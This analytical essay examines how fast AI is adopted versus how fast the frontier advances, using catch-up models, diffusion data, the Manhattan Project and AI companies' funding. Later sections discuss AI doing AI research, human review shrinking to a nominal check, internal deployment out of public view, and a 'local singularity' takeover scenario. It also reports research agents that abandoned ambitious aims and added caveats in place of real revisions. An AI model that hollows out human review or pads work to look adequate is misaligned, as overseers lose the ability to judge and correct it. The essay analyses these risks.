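| 1 | 0.2 | 1.15 | 6.7 |

When a = 0, the frontier depends entirely on its users. Its growth rate would be 1 if they adopted everything at once, but their slowness cuts it to 0.27. Doubling the speed of absorption raises the growth rate by a third. When a = 1, the same doubling raises it by only about 6%, because little of the frontier's growth comes from its users.

Even with a = 0, slow adoption both slows the frontier and widens the gap. If φ falls tenfold, from 0.1 to 0.01, the frontier's growth falls only to about 0.095, roughly a third of what it was, and the gap widens from 3.7 to 10.5. Users who pay for everything still slow the frontier less than one might expect, because as they fall behind, the frontier slows by less than they do.

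If a = 1, teaching people to absorb technology faster nearly halves the gap and hardly speeds up the frontier. If a = 0, the frontier speeds up in response, so the gap shrinks less.

Adding the ceiling makes the contrast sharper. People following at their maximum speed, with g = 0.02 and c = 0.10 as before, reach a steady state at

A/T = (g + c − a)/(b + c)

This is above zero only if *a* is smaller than g + c, which is 0.12 here. With a = 0 and b = 1, the frontier would grow at 1 if people kept up, but it slows to about 0.11, a pace they can just match. They remain far behind, but the gap stops growing at about 9. With a = 0.30 they fall behind for good, however large *b* is. If a frontier can outrun its users without their help, it will do so even if it gains a lot from them, because their contribution shrinks towards zero as they fall behind.

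The dispute therefore depends on how much frontier progress relies on wide use, and in particular on whether the frontier would still advance faster than people can absorb it if their use contributed nothing. The absorption argument, in the version where people keep pace with the frontier itself, holds only if *a* is small, while the few-users argument requires it to be large. If there were no limit to how fast people could absorb new technology, *a* would matter less, because they would end up a fixed distance behind the frontier however fast it moved.

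Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes two pictures of AI that differ in this way. In the scenario *AI 2027*, developers build superintelligence in relative isolation in a research lab, which amounts to a large *a*. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, progress comes from feedback between research and everyday use, so it depends mostly on *b*.

Narayanan gives a non-financial reason for a large *b*. In a slide titled "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation", he argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now needs to learn by doing. If so, developers need people to use their systems in order to improve them. But by innovation he means products, so his argument is stronger for products than for the models behind them. For AI, the size of *a* depends on who pays for frontier development and how many research steps still need a person.

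### What the models leave out

The equations treat technology as a single quantity, so one level of technology can be three or eleven times another. Nelson and Phelps could do this because they assumed that better technology acts like more workers, so doubling *A* has the same effect as doubling the workforce. AI capability has no such unit. A program may double its score on a test without becoming twice as useful, or, like the translation software, become useful all at once after a small improvement.

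The curves are also smooth, while large technologies tend to arrive in generations. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* models growth driven by technologies such as the steam engine and electricity, each of which raises output only after people have invested in enough things that go with it. In the first phase of each cycle, output grows slowly or falls, and faster growth starts only in the second. If developers depended on users for money, they would have the least during the first phase, and a frontier with a small *a* might stall then.

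The calculations above hold the speed φ constant, but a technology can change it. A tool with built-in explanations might raise φ, and frequent replacements might lower it if people stop learning versions they expect to lose within months. φ is also difficult to measure. Stokey (2021), reviewing studies of how technologies spread, warns that good data on diffusion are scarce and that for many innovations there are none.

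Nelson and Phelps's *T* stands for techniques available to anyone able to use them. A developer that keeps its best system for internal use has a frontier beyond *T*. The public may then trail that frontier by much more than the gap between *T* and *A*, and faster learning does not close the extra distance.

Finally, *A* is an average. An A/T of one eleventh could describe a society in which everyone uses technology well behind the frontier, or one in which one person in eleven works at the frontier and the other ten have nothing. The equation for λ does not distinguish between these societies, but developers would, because in the second every customer wants the newest version and has the skill to use it.

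## How fast have technologies spread, and how fast is AI spreading?

In the models of the last section, slower absorption always widened the gap, so it matters how slow absorption is in practice and whether it is getting faster. Economists have two centuries of data on how countries adopted new technologies, and a few years of surveys on AI.

### When technologies arrive

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries, including steamships, railways, telephones, cars, personal computers and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

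There are no records of when most technologies reached most countries, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the dates from how use of each technology grew. Use climbs steeply when a technology is new to a country and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started late. In a 2008 draft of their paper, they dated the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

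In about a third of cases, the method either could not date adoption precisely or dated it more than ten years before the invention. Comin and Hobijn discarded those results. They had especially little data on old technologies in poor countries, so they probably underestimated the adoption lags there.

In their draft, Comin and Hobijn found that for every ten years later a technology was invented, countries adopted it about 4.3 years faster. The trend was almost equally steep before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. They noted that it could not go on forever. The adoption lag measures how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, not how many people use it, because a country can begin to use a technology when only a few producers there take it up.

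### How much people use them

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) measures arrival and use separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. If a country gets the telephone twenty years late, its growth curve for telephones moves to the right. If it gets the telephone on time but installs half as many lines as another country with the same income, its curve is lower. Comin and Mestieri call the height of the curve the intensity of use.

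| Technology | Year of invention | Average arrival lag (years) | Intensity of use in the average country, compared with Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

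The figures come from the 2017 manuscript of the paper, with the logarithms in the last column converted to percentages.

Comin and Mestieri found that arrival lags, the time technologies take to reach a country, fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones and so converged. But the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries use technologies is larger for recent technologies than for those of 200 years ago. This gap did not widen steadily, and it is larger for telephones and cars than for computers and the internet.

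Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri calculate that differences in how technologies spread account for about three quarters of this increase. Late arrival of technologies mattered most in the nineteenth century, and less intensive use of them mattered most in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain why intensity of use diverged between countries.

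*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended this work to 31 technologies. They report that 4G mobile networks took an average of only two years to arrive, and that developing countries used 4G 35% more intensively than advanced economies. They take the heavier use as evidence that poorer countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile.

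But for mobile networks, Fink and colleagues counted everyone within reach of a signal. A village with 4G coverage counts in full even if nobody there owns a phone. Their estimates for developing countries were only about 43% of the level in advanced economies for mobile phones and 44% for the internet. So their evidence that the gap has closed is about access.

These lags also depend on the starting date. Fink and colleagues give solar power a lag of 56 years, counting from the silicon cell that Bell Laboratories made in 1954, and electric cars a lag of 37 years, counting from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although people were already driving electric cars in 1900. Similarly, AI seems to have spread very slowly if we count from the first neural networks of the 1950s, but faster than almost anything before it if we count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

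### Electricity and the rebuilding of factories

A technology can arrive decades before people absorb it, as electric power did. Light bulbs became available in 1879, and New York and London had generating stations in 1881 (History News Network). David (1990) found that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach 50%.

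In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to every machine. Owners stacked the floors around the engine. Many first used electricity by replacing the steam engine with one large motor and changing nothing else, which gained them little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then build on a single floor, arrange machines in the order of the work, and switch off the ones they didn't need. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates this change to between 1880 and 1930. He argues that the energy electric motors saved mattered less than the extra output factories got from the same workers and equipment.

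David thought that owners had good reasons to wait, because a steam-powered factory that still worked was too valuable to knock down. This is strong evidence that people need time to reorganise work around a technology, but it may overstate how long they need for AI, because a firm can change its software and procedures without replacing a building that lasts for decades.

### The productivity J-curve

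The rebuilding also makes a new technology look less productive at first than it is. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains that a firm adopting a technology such as electricity or computing also has to redesign its processes, train its workers and develop new products. Statisticians count what the firm spends on this work but mostly miss the value it creates.

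Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning the work, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten workers have made something valuable. When the redesign is finished, all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units. Statisticians now record a large rise in productivity, which they overestimate because they never counted the redesign as an investment. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve.

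Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If a firm's market value rises by more than its recorded investment, they attribute the difference to assets that accountants have missed. Applied to computer hardware and software, this method puts the level of American productivity 11.3% above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Share prices are an imperfect guide because they also rise when investors expect a firm to dominate its market.

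The J-curve makes poor early results hard to interpret, because a technology that will prove useful in ten years and one that never will can both do badly in their first few years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that some economists think productivity growth is weak because the new technology is less useful than its admirers believe.

### Four ways to count AI users

Estimates of how far AI has spread differ enormously because they count different things.

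Weekly user counts measure how many people use a technology at least occasionally. OpenAI counts anyone who sends ChatGPT at least one message in a week, so someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who works with it all day. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a paper by OpenAI and academic researchers, puts the number of weekly users at about 700 million in July 2025.

*Share of work hours.* *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, uses a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 to estimate the share of all work hours, including those of nonusers, that workers spend using generative AI. The share rose from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025, or a little over two hours in a forty-hour week.

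*Share of firms.* The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of American firms whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). The result depends heavily on the wording. The Bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes to that in autumn 2025. The survey also counts a firm where one clerk drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one that has reorganised every department around AI.

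In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These are managers' own judgments, and "any effect" can be tiny. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has little reason to understate the benefits.

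Of the four measures, only profit comes close to what the absorption argument is about, because a company that has successfully reorganised its work should eventually see a difference in its accounts.

### Where the work gets stuck

Programmers adopted AI early, so software firms are a good place to see what happens afterward. He and colleagues (2026) studied developers who were required to use AI. Code changes per developer rose to 2.09 times the earlier level. This measures activity, and developers may also split their work into more and smaller changes when managers are watching how much they use a tool.

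Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang compared AI's effects on coding, software releases and downloads, in a study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases, the finished versions that developers publish, rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only part of making software. Someone also has to decide what to build, check that the code works and fix what breaks, and users have to want the result.

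The formula from the discussion of Max More's argument gives a rough idea of how much work lies outside coding. Suppose that writing code is a share *s* of the work behind a release, that AI makes it 2.8 times faster, and that nothing else changes. If releases rise by 30%, *s* is about 0.36. Even if AI wrote code instantly, releases would then rise by only about 56%. The real figures will vary between projects, and the 2.8 comes from a 180% increase, the upper end of what the researchers found.

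The modest rise in releases supports More, as well as Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected slow steps to hold back fast ones. But the slow steps may not stay slow. If AI also becomes reliable at testing and reviewing code, *s* will rise and so will the limit. The weak response in downloads may be harder to change, because it depends on how much software people want and how much time they have to use it.

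### Is AI spreading unusually fast?

Narayanan and Kapoor "completely disagree" with people who think that AI is spreading at unprecedented speed. In their guide on AI as Normal Technology, they argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. In surveys by the American Medical Association, a majority of doctors used AI, but those uses included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

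Narayanan and Kapoor are particularly critical of a popular chart in which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Instagram, Facebook or Netflix. Unlike a chatbot, a social network is of little use until your friends join, and Netflix began with few films and required a subscription. They add that two months is too short for users to change how they work, and that ChatGPT had apparently only reached 200 million users a year later.

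Their point about comparison is fair, but the one about the slowdown is weaker. The 100 million was an outside estimate of monthly users, while OpenAI reports weekly users, which is a stricter count. OpenAI's weekly count then more than tripled to about 700 million by mid-2025, so the early flattening did not last.

Several readers disagreed with the guide in the comments on AI as Normal Technology. One pointed out that most people don't need a thinking model to find out how to clean their sneakers, so a low share of users choosing one is weak evidence of how useful they find AI. The reader also quoted OpenAI's estimate that about 70% of consumer ChatGPT use is unrelated to work. Another, linking to an analysis from the research institute Epoch AI, thought the guide probably underestimated diffusion because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost any other companies' had before.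 This reader conceded that revenue can mislead, since some people pay for a subscription they hardly use.

Bick, Blandin and Deming offer a better comparison than the chart by measuring each technology from its first mass-market product. Three years after that product's launch, about 55% of working-age Americans had used generative AI, compared with about 20% for the personal computer and 30% for the internet. But the computer cost thousands of dollars, while ChatGPT was free to anyone who already had a phone. Much of the difference therefore reflects money people had already spent on earlier technologies.

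AI seems to have reached people unusually fast, but it is much less clear whether they are absorbing it unusually fast. The share of work hours involving AI is more comparable to David's measure for electricity than the number of users is, because both measure how much of the work involves the new technology. Electric motors supplied under 5% of factory power in 1899, and AI was involved in 5.7% of work hours in August 2025. If that share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach 50% in about 21 years, almost the same time that factories took. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will get there in about five years. Both projections rest on two surveys taken nine months apart, which is too short a period to show which pattern growth is following. The share might also level off well below 50%.

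Narayanan and Kapoor think AI differs from earlier technologies in one way, though they initially dismissed the difference as an illusion. In the 1990s, people often put off getting the internet for years because computers were too expensive. In the meantime they used it at work or at a friend's house, so they had some idea how to use it by the time they bought a computer. New AI capabilities are available as soon as people hear of them, so people have to decide whether to use them before they have had time to learn how. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, but that it feels dramatically faster.

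That may understate the effect on people's ability to keep pace. While people could not yet afford a computer, both they and legislators could watch what computers did to others. If arrival lags are close to zero, people lose that time to observe, even if they take just as long as before to reorganise their work.

### Adoption and the frontier over the same months

The most advanced AI systems improved quickly during the period the Census figures cover. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. It later put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, at 16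 hours or more. The time horizon therefore at least tripled in about four months, but the exact increase is unknown because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

From November 2025 to July 2026, the share of American firms using AI rose by a factor of about 1.2. Dividing the growth in METR's time horizon by this factor would not give the gap T/A from the catch-up equation, or show that the frontier is pulling away from its users, because a share of firms and a length of task are in different units. The share of firms also can't exceed 100%, while a time horizon has no such limit. METR's tasks are mostly in software and similar technical work, and a system that succeeds half the time on a sixteen-hour task may not be reliable enough for a firm to use. Most importantly, the Census Bureau counts whether a firm uses AI, not which version it uses, so a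 firm that said yes in both surveys may have switched to a much better system in between without changing the count.

The comparison is more useful as a test of whether AI developers can advance before their customers catch up. Over a year in which the time horizons of AI models grew several times longer, McKinsey found no increase in the share of companies where AI had any effect on profit. If developers could advance only after customers had absorbed and profited from the previous version, progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is evidence against the strictest version of the absorption argument, though only over a short period. Customers might have paid because they expected future profits, and they may stop if those profits never arrive.

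In the last section's models, people also catch up with the frontier by their own efforts. With software, the developer can do some of the catching up for them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a feature that decides when to use a thinking model. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of thinking models rose dramatically, although users had not learned anything new or chosen a different product. A company that wrote rules for its staff's use of a chatbot in 2025 might find a far more capable system behind the same chat window a year later. Its staff would then be using technology close to the frontier under rules written for the old system.

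## Can a technology advance when only a few people use it?

Over the past year AI systems improved several times over, while the share of companies that profited from AI stayed flat. Somebody paid for that progress without waiting for the average customer, which is consistent with the argument that a few users are enough. The assumption most likely to be wrong in that argument is that the fastest adopters can supply the money, skill and materials for the next version by themselves. Suppose the next version costs a billion dollars to develop. Ten million customers paying 100 dollars each can cover that, and so can 100 customers paying 10 million each. A small group is enough if the technology is worth a great deal to each member, as weapons are to governments.

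A technology with few direct users can advance quickly when many other people pay for it indirectly. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and it sells them to a handful of chipmakers. Those chipmakers can afford machines that cost well over 100 million dollars each only because billions of people buy phones and computers.

### What the fast group still needs from everyone else

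In 1998, Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, was one of 13 people who commented on Vinge's prediction at Hanson's invitation. He expected most of humanity to take no part in a technological runaway. A small group might advance far ahead of everyone else, but glitches and power failures would interrupt its progress, and it would have to protect its supplies from "outraged humanity". He thought physical power would still "depend upon interfacing with the rest of us".

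Michael Nielsen quoted Benford's whole comment in *Singularity: remarks on Benford's comments* and found its main point questionable. He asked what would happen if a superintelligence could get around the obstacles, or if the interruptions were only temporary. But he valued one idea he drew from it, that a change can take a different length of time for an individual than for a large group, and that people should argue for each timescale separately. Vinge disagreed with Benford only about the need for other people. He found it plausible that the breakaway group would soon have its own infrastructure and not depend much on "the stay-behinds".

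In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) made an economic objection similar to Benford's, that futurists tend to imagine small groups as far more self-sufficient than they are likely to be. In what he called a "local singularity", a small country or a company makes advances that help it make further advances, until it is strong enough to take over everything. This would need a field of technology whose progress depends only on work in that field, and Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen one. Designing smaller chips, for example, keeps getting harder, and a richer world copes by spending more on it.

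Hanson's evidence is that isolated regions used to grow more slowly than connected ones, which is a good reason to expect a group that cuts itself off to fall behind. But a fast group can stay connected by continuing to buy materials, power and labour from people who don't know how it will use them.

### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a very large-scale example of a technology advancing with few users. In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. The US Army took charge of building a bomb in the summer of 1942, and that December Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor. The Army tested a bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, six years and eight months after Hahn and Strassmann's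 discovery, and Nagasaki three days later.

The Manhattan Project had one customer, the American government, which spent about two billion dollars on it, less than 1% of what the country produced in 1945. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women turned dials to keep needles in position, and learned after Hiroshima that they had been separating uranium for a bomb.

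In August 1945, *Life* magazine estimated that a few dozen people had understood the whole Manhattan Project and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. That is probably too low, because scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory discussed the bomb openly with one another. But Harry Truman did not know the details while he was vice president. He got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president, when Soviet spies had already been reporting on the project for years.

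Benford's point about the physical world holds for the Manhattan Project, which used uranium ore from the Belgian Congo, borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury for its magnets, and relied on the chemical company DuPont to build the reactors that made its plutonium. But this dependence gave the miners no influence, because they did not know what the ore was for. People can influence a project by withholding something it needs only if they know what it is for and are free to refuse.

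Some of the scientists who knew about the atomic bomb tried to change how it would be used. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. In July the physicist Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures for a petition against using it without first giving Japan a chance to surrender. The government bombed Hiroshima in August without a demonstration.

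After Hiroshima the public could take part in the argument, and within a year it had some influence. Many scientists opposed a bill they thought would leave the armed forces too much control over atomic energy, and Congress passed a different one, the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. A civilian commission took over from the Army the following January. The act also barred the United States from sharing nuclear secrets, even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

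International agreement took much longer. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under international control, and in August 1949 it tested its own bomb, ending a four-year American monopoly. In 1963, after years of protest about radioactive fallout, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, and nine states have the weapons today.

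The atomic bomb is strong evidence that a technology can advance quickly with few users. It was developed for a single user with no consumer market, so in the earlier equation *a* was large and *b* was zero. It is weaker evidence about companies, because they cannot tax people or keep wartime secrets.

The public had no say over whether the U.S. government built the atomic bomb or used it on Japan, but it later had some say over who controlled the weapons and where governments could test them. It had time to act because no government used the bomb in war after Nagasaki, which the public could not have counted on in 1945.

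### Who pays for frontier AI?

Private companies produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025 (Stanford HAI, 2026). Unlike a wartime government, these companies have to persuade somebody to pay.

Customers pay some of the cost, but the published figures are not very reliable. Sherwood News (2026) quoted OpenAI's finance chief as saying that annualised revenue exceeded 20 billion dollars in 2025. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relies on unnamed sources. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed 65 billion dollars. These figures project recent sales over a full year, so they can be too high if customers leave. They also don't show how many people the money comes from. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, while one software firm may pay for agents that run all day.

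If both 2026 figures are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about 135 billion dollars a year. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about 725 billion dollars on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Much of that is for AI. The comparison is rough, because data centres last for years and are also used for other work, and the four companies have AI revenue of their own. Even so, spending on buildings and equipment is well above sales.

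Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon can cover much of the difference with money from advertising, software and online shopping. That money comes from technologies that became widespread years ago. Someone who refuses to use AI still helps to pay for it when they search the web or order parcels online.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors for the money that customers don't provide. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that investors still finance most of their spending because of what they expect from the companies in the future. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune in June that Anthropic was valued at almost a trillion dollars as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Investors who pay such a price are betting that many more people and firms will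 pay for AI later.

AI developers therefore don't need today's customers to adopt each version before they build the next one, but they need investors to believe that customers will adopt it eventually. Slow adoption could still slow frontier development, after a delay and perhaps abruptly. Suppose a company spends 50 billion dollars a year, 20 billion from customers and 30 billion from investors. If the investors lose confidence and stop funding it, its spending falls by 60% at once. Returning to the old budget on revenue alone would take about ten months if revenue triples every year, or about three and a half years if it grows by 30% a year.

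Investors cannot increase their spending at this rate for long either. If it grew by 77% a year, spending of 725 billion dollars would exceed the world's present annual output, roughly 120 trillion dollars, in about nine years. Cunningham and colleagues give the possibility that developers "run out of GDP" as one reason AI progress may not accelerate. The spending has to level off unless AI makes the whole economy much larger, which would take wide adoption, and that is slow according to the absorption argument.

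People who never use AI can also obstruct it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Unlike the miners in the Congo, the residents knew what the buildings were for and could object.

### When the developer is its own best customer

A developer can use a system itself before selling it, or without ever selling it. The developer needs no customer's permission, its staff already understand the technology, and any time they save can go into building the next version. The most important users of an AI system might therefore be a few thousand people at the company that made it.

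Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to Nolan, Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that engineers accept into the company's shared codebase. The figure measures only the amount of code, so a thousand routine lines count for more than one line that solves a hard problem. It also doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

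In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any bias in the models' judgment would affect the result.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. The share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting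 four to eight hours had still needed human intervention.

The companies reporting these figures are raising money on the promise of such progress, and each counts something different. The reported effect also shrinks as the measure gets closer to research itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that surveyed staff thought Claude made them about four times as productive. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

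Even insiders can fall behind. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) describes taking paternity leave in November 2025 from Anthropic, which he co-founded. When he returned in late February, some of his colleagues had stopped writing code and were instead directing AI systems and checking their work. Clark had been using the new model at home, but had not realised how much it had changed the company.

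Outsiders have less information to work with. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit the full cybersecurity abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, and 9to5Google reported the same month that Google was restricting early access to its new Gemini 4 Argon. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Stanford HAI also reports that the developers of several of the largest systems no longer disclose their training code or how much data they used.

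There are good reasons to restrict a model that could help attackers, but the restriction also keeps most of the people it protects from examining what the model can do. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, discussed this problem in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, meaning companies' use of their own AI systems. It warned that companies could use their most capable systems for AI research out of public view, so that governments and the public would learn of rapid progress late.

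Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested reversing the usual arrangement, so that the company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research and everyone else would have access to it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Howard claimed that the frontier would then stop advancing, but the company in second place could use the best model to overtake the leader. His rule would still stop a leader from using its best model to extend its lead, and it would let outsiders examine that model.

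### Human steps and Amdahl's law

As Claude writes more of Anthropic's code, human review has become the slowest part of the work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the formula used earlier for the medicine that still has to go through trials.

Suppose that some of the work on a new AI model stays at human pace and that AI does the rest 20 times faster.

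| Work that stays at human pace | Speed of the whole process | Share of the new total time that human steps take up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 95% |
| 10% | 6.9 times | 69% |
| 2% | 14.5 times | 29% |
| None | 20 times | 0% |

In the 10% case, for example, the work takes 0.1 + 0.9/20 = 0.145 of the original time, which is 6.9 times faster.

From this position, the developer gains much more speed by removing people than by improving the AI. If AI did its part 40 times faster instead of 20, the whole process would run 8.2 times faster. If the developer kept the same AI and cut the human-paced work from 10% to 2%, it would run 14.5 times faster.

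If 10% of the work stayed at human pace, a project that used to take a year would take 53 days, and people would have about 36 of those days to look at results and change direction. If only 2% did, the project would take 25 days, and they would have about a week. Some of the lost time doesn't matter, such as days spent waiting for a signature. But people also need time to choose what to build, judge whether it is safe, and refuse to continue, which are the steps where they can shape a technology.

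A developer can keep a human review step even when people no longer really make the decision. A reviewer with an hour to check what used to be a day's worth of code can approve it without having time to judge it well. Clark describes people at Anthropic moving to a "verification layer" above the AI systems, and says one of the company's largest tasks is working out how to get out of the systems' way productively, because people are often what slows them down.

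The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which people keep control of the direction but a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In that scenario, far fewer people would be in a position to object to what the company was doing, even if each of the 100 kept as much say as before.

Even if no people were involved, experiments would still limit how fast a technology could advance. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. Even if experiments made up only a tenth of the work, the whole could never run more than ten times faster unless someone could speed them up.

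### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The few-users argument would hold most fully if AI systems could speed up their own improvement without more researchers or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. It happens if the product of three numbers is more than 1, which they estimate is not yet the case.

- *The return to research* is how fast AI algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this to 1.
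- *The effect of better algorithms on capability* is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines more than 40 tests, each time algorithms become about 2.7 times more efficient.
- *The effect of capability on research* is how much more research the same staff and computers get done when the model they use scores one point higher. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence for it.

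With the first two numbers at 1 and 6.5, the third has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

To see how close AI is to this, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model did not show conclusively that AI sped up engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold speed-up. Spread evenly over 16 points, this is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), well short of 15%.

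Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If research is moving less than twice as fast, as Anthropic believed in August, the gain is less than about 4.5% per point.

Other inputs could reverse the conclusion. The 15% threshold depends on an estimate that algorithms become three times more efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. If that is right and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the average gain of 9% per point would exceed it. Recent gains may also be higher than that average, which covers 16 points. If AI's help had grown from twofold to fourfold during the last four points alone, the gain would have been about 19% for each of them. Cunningham and colleagues say that the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out a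 self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), whether improvements build on one another depends on whether AI's help with research grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Improvements can start building on one another before anyone notices progress speeding up, and progress can be fast even if they don't. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could rapidly get better at tasks where a program can check the answer, such as making code run faster, but improve more slowly at the messier work that makes up most of the economy.

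Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, tested AI agents on research that no program can check. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model access, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

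The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the original authors', then abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same ways.

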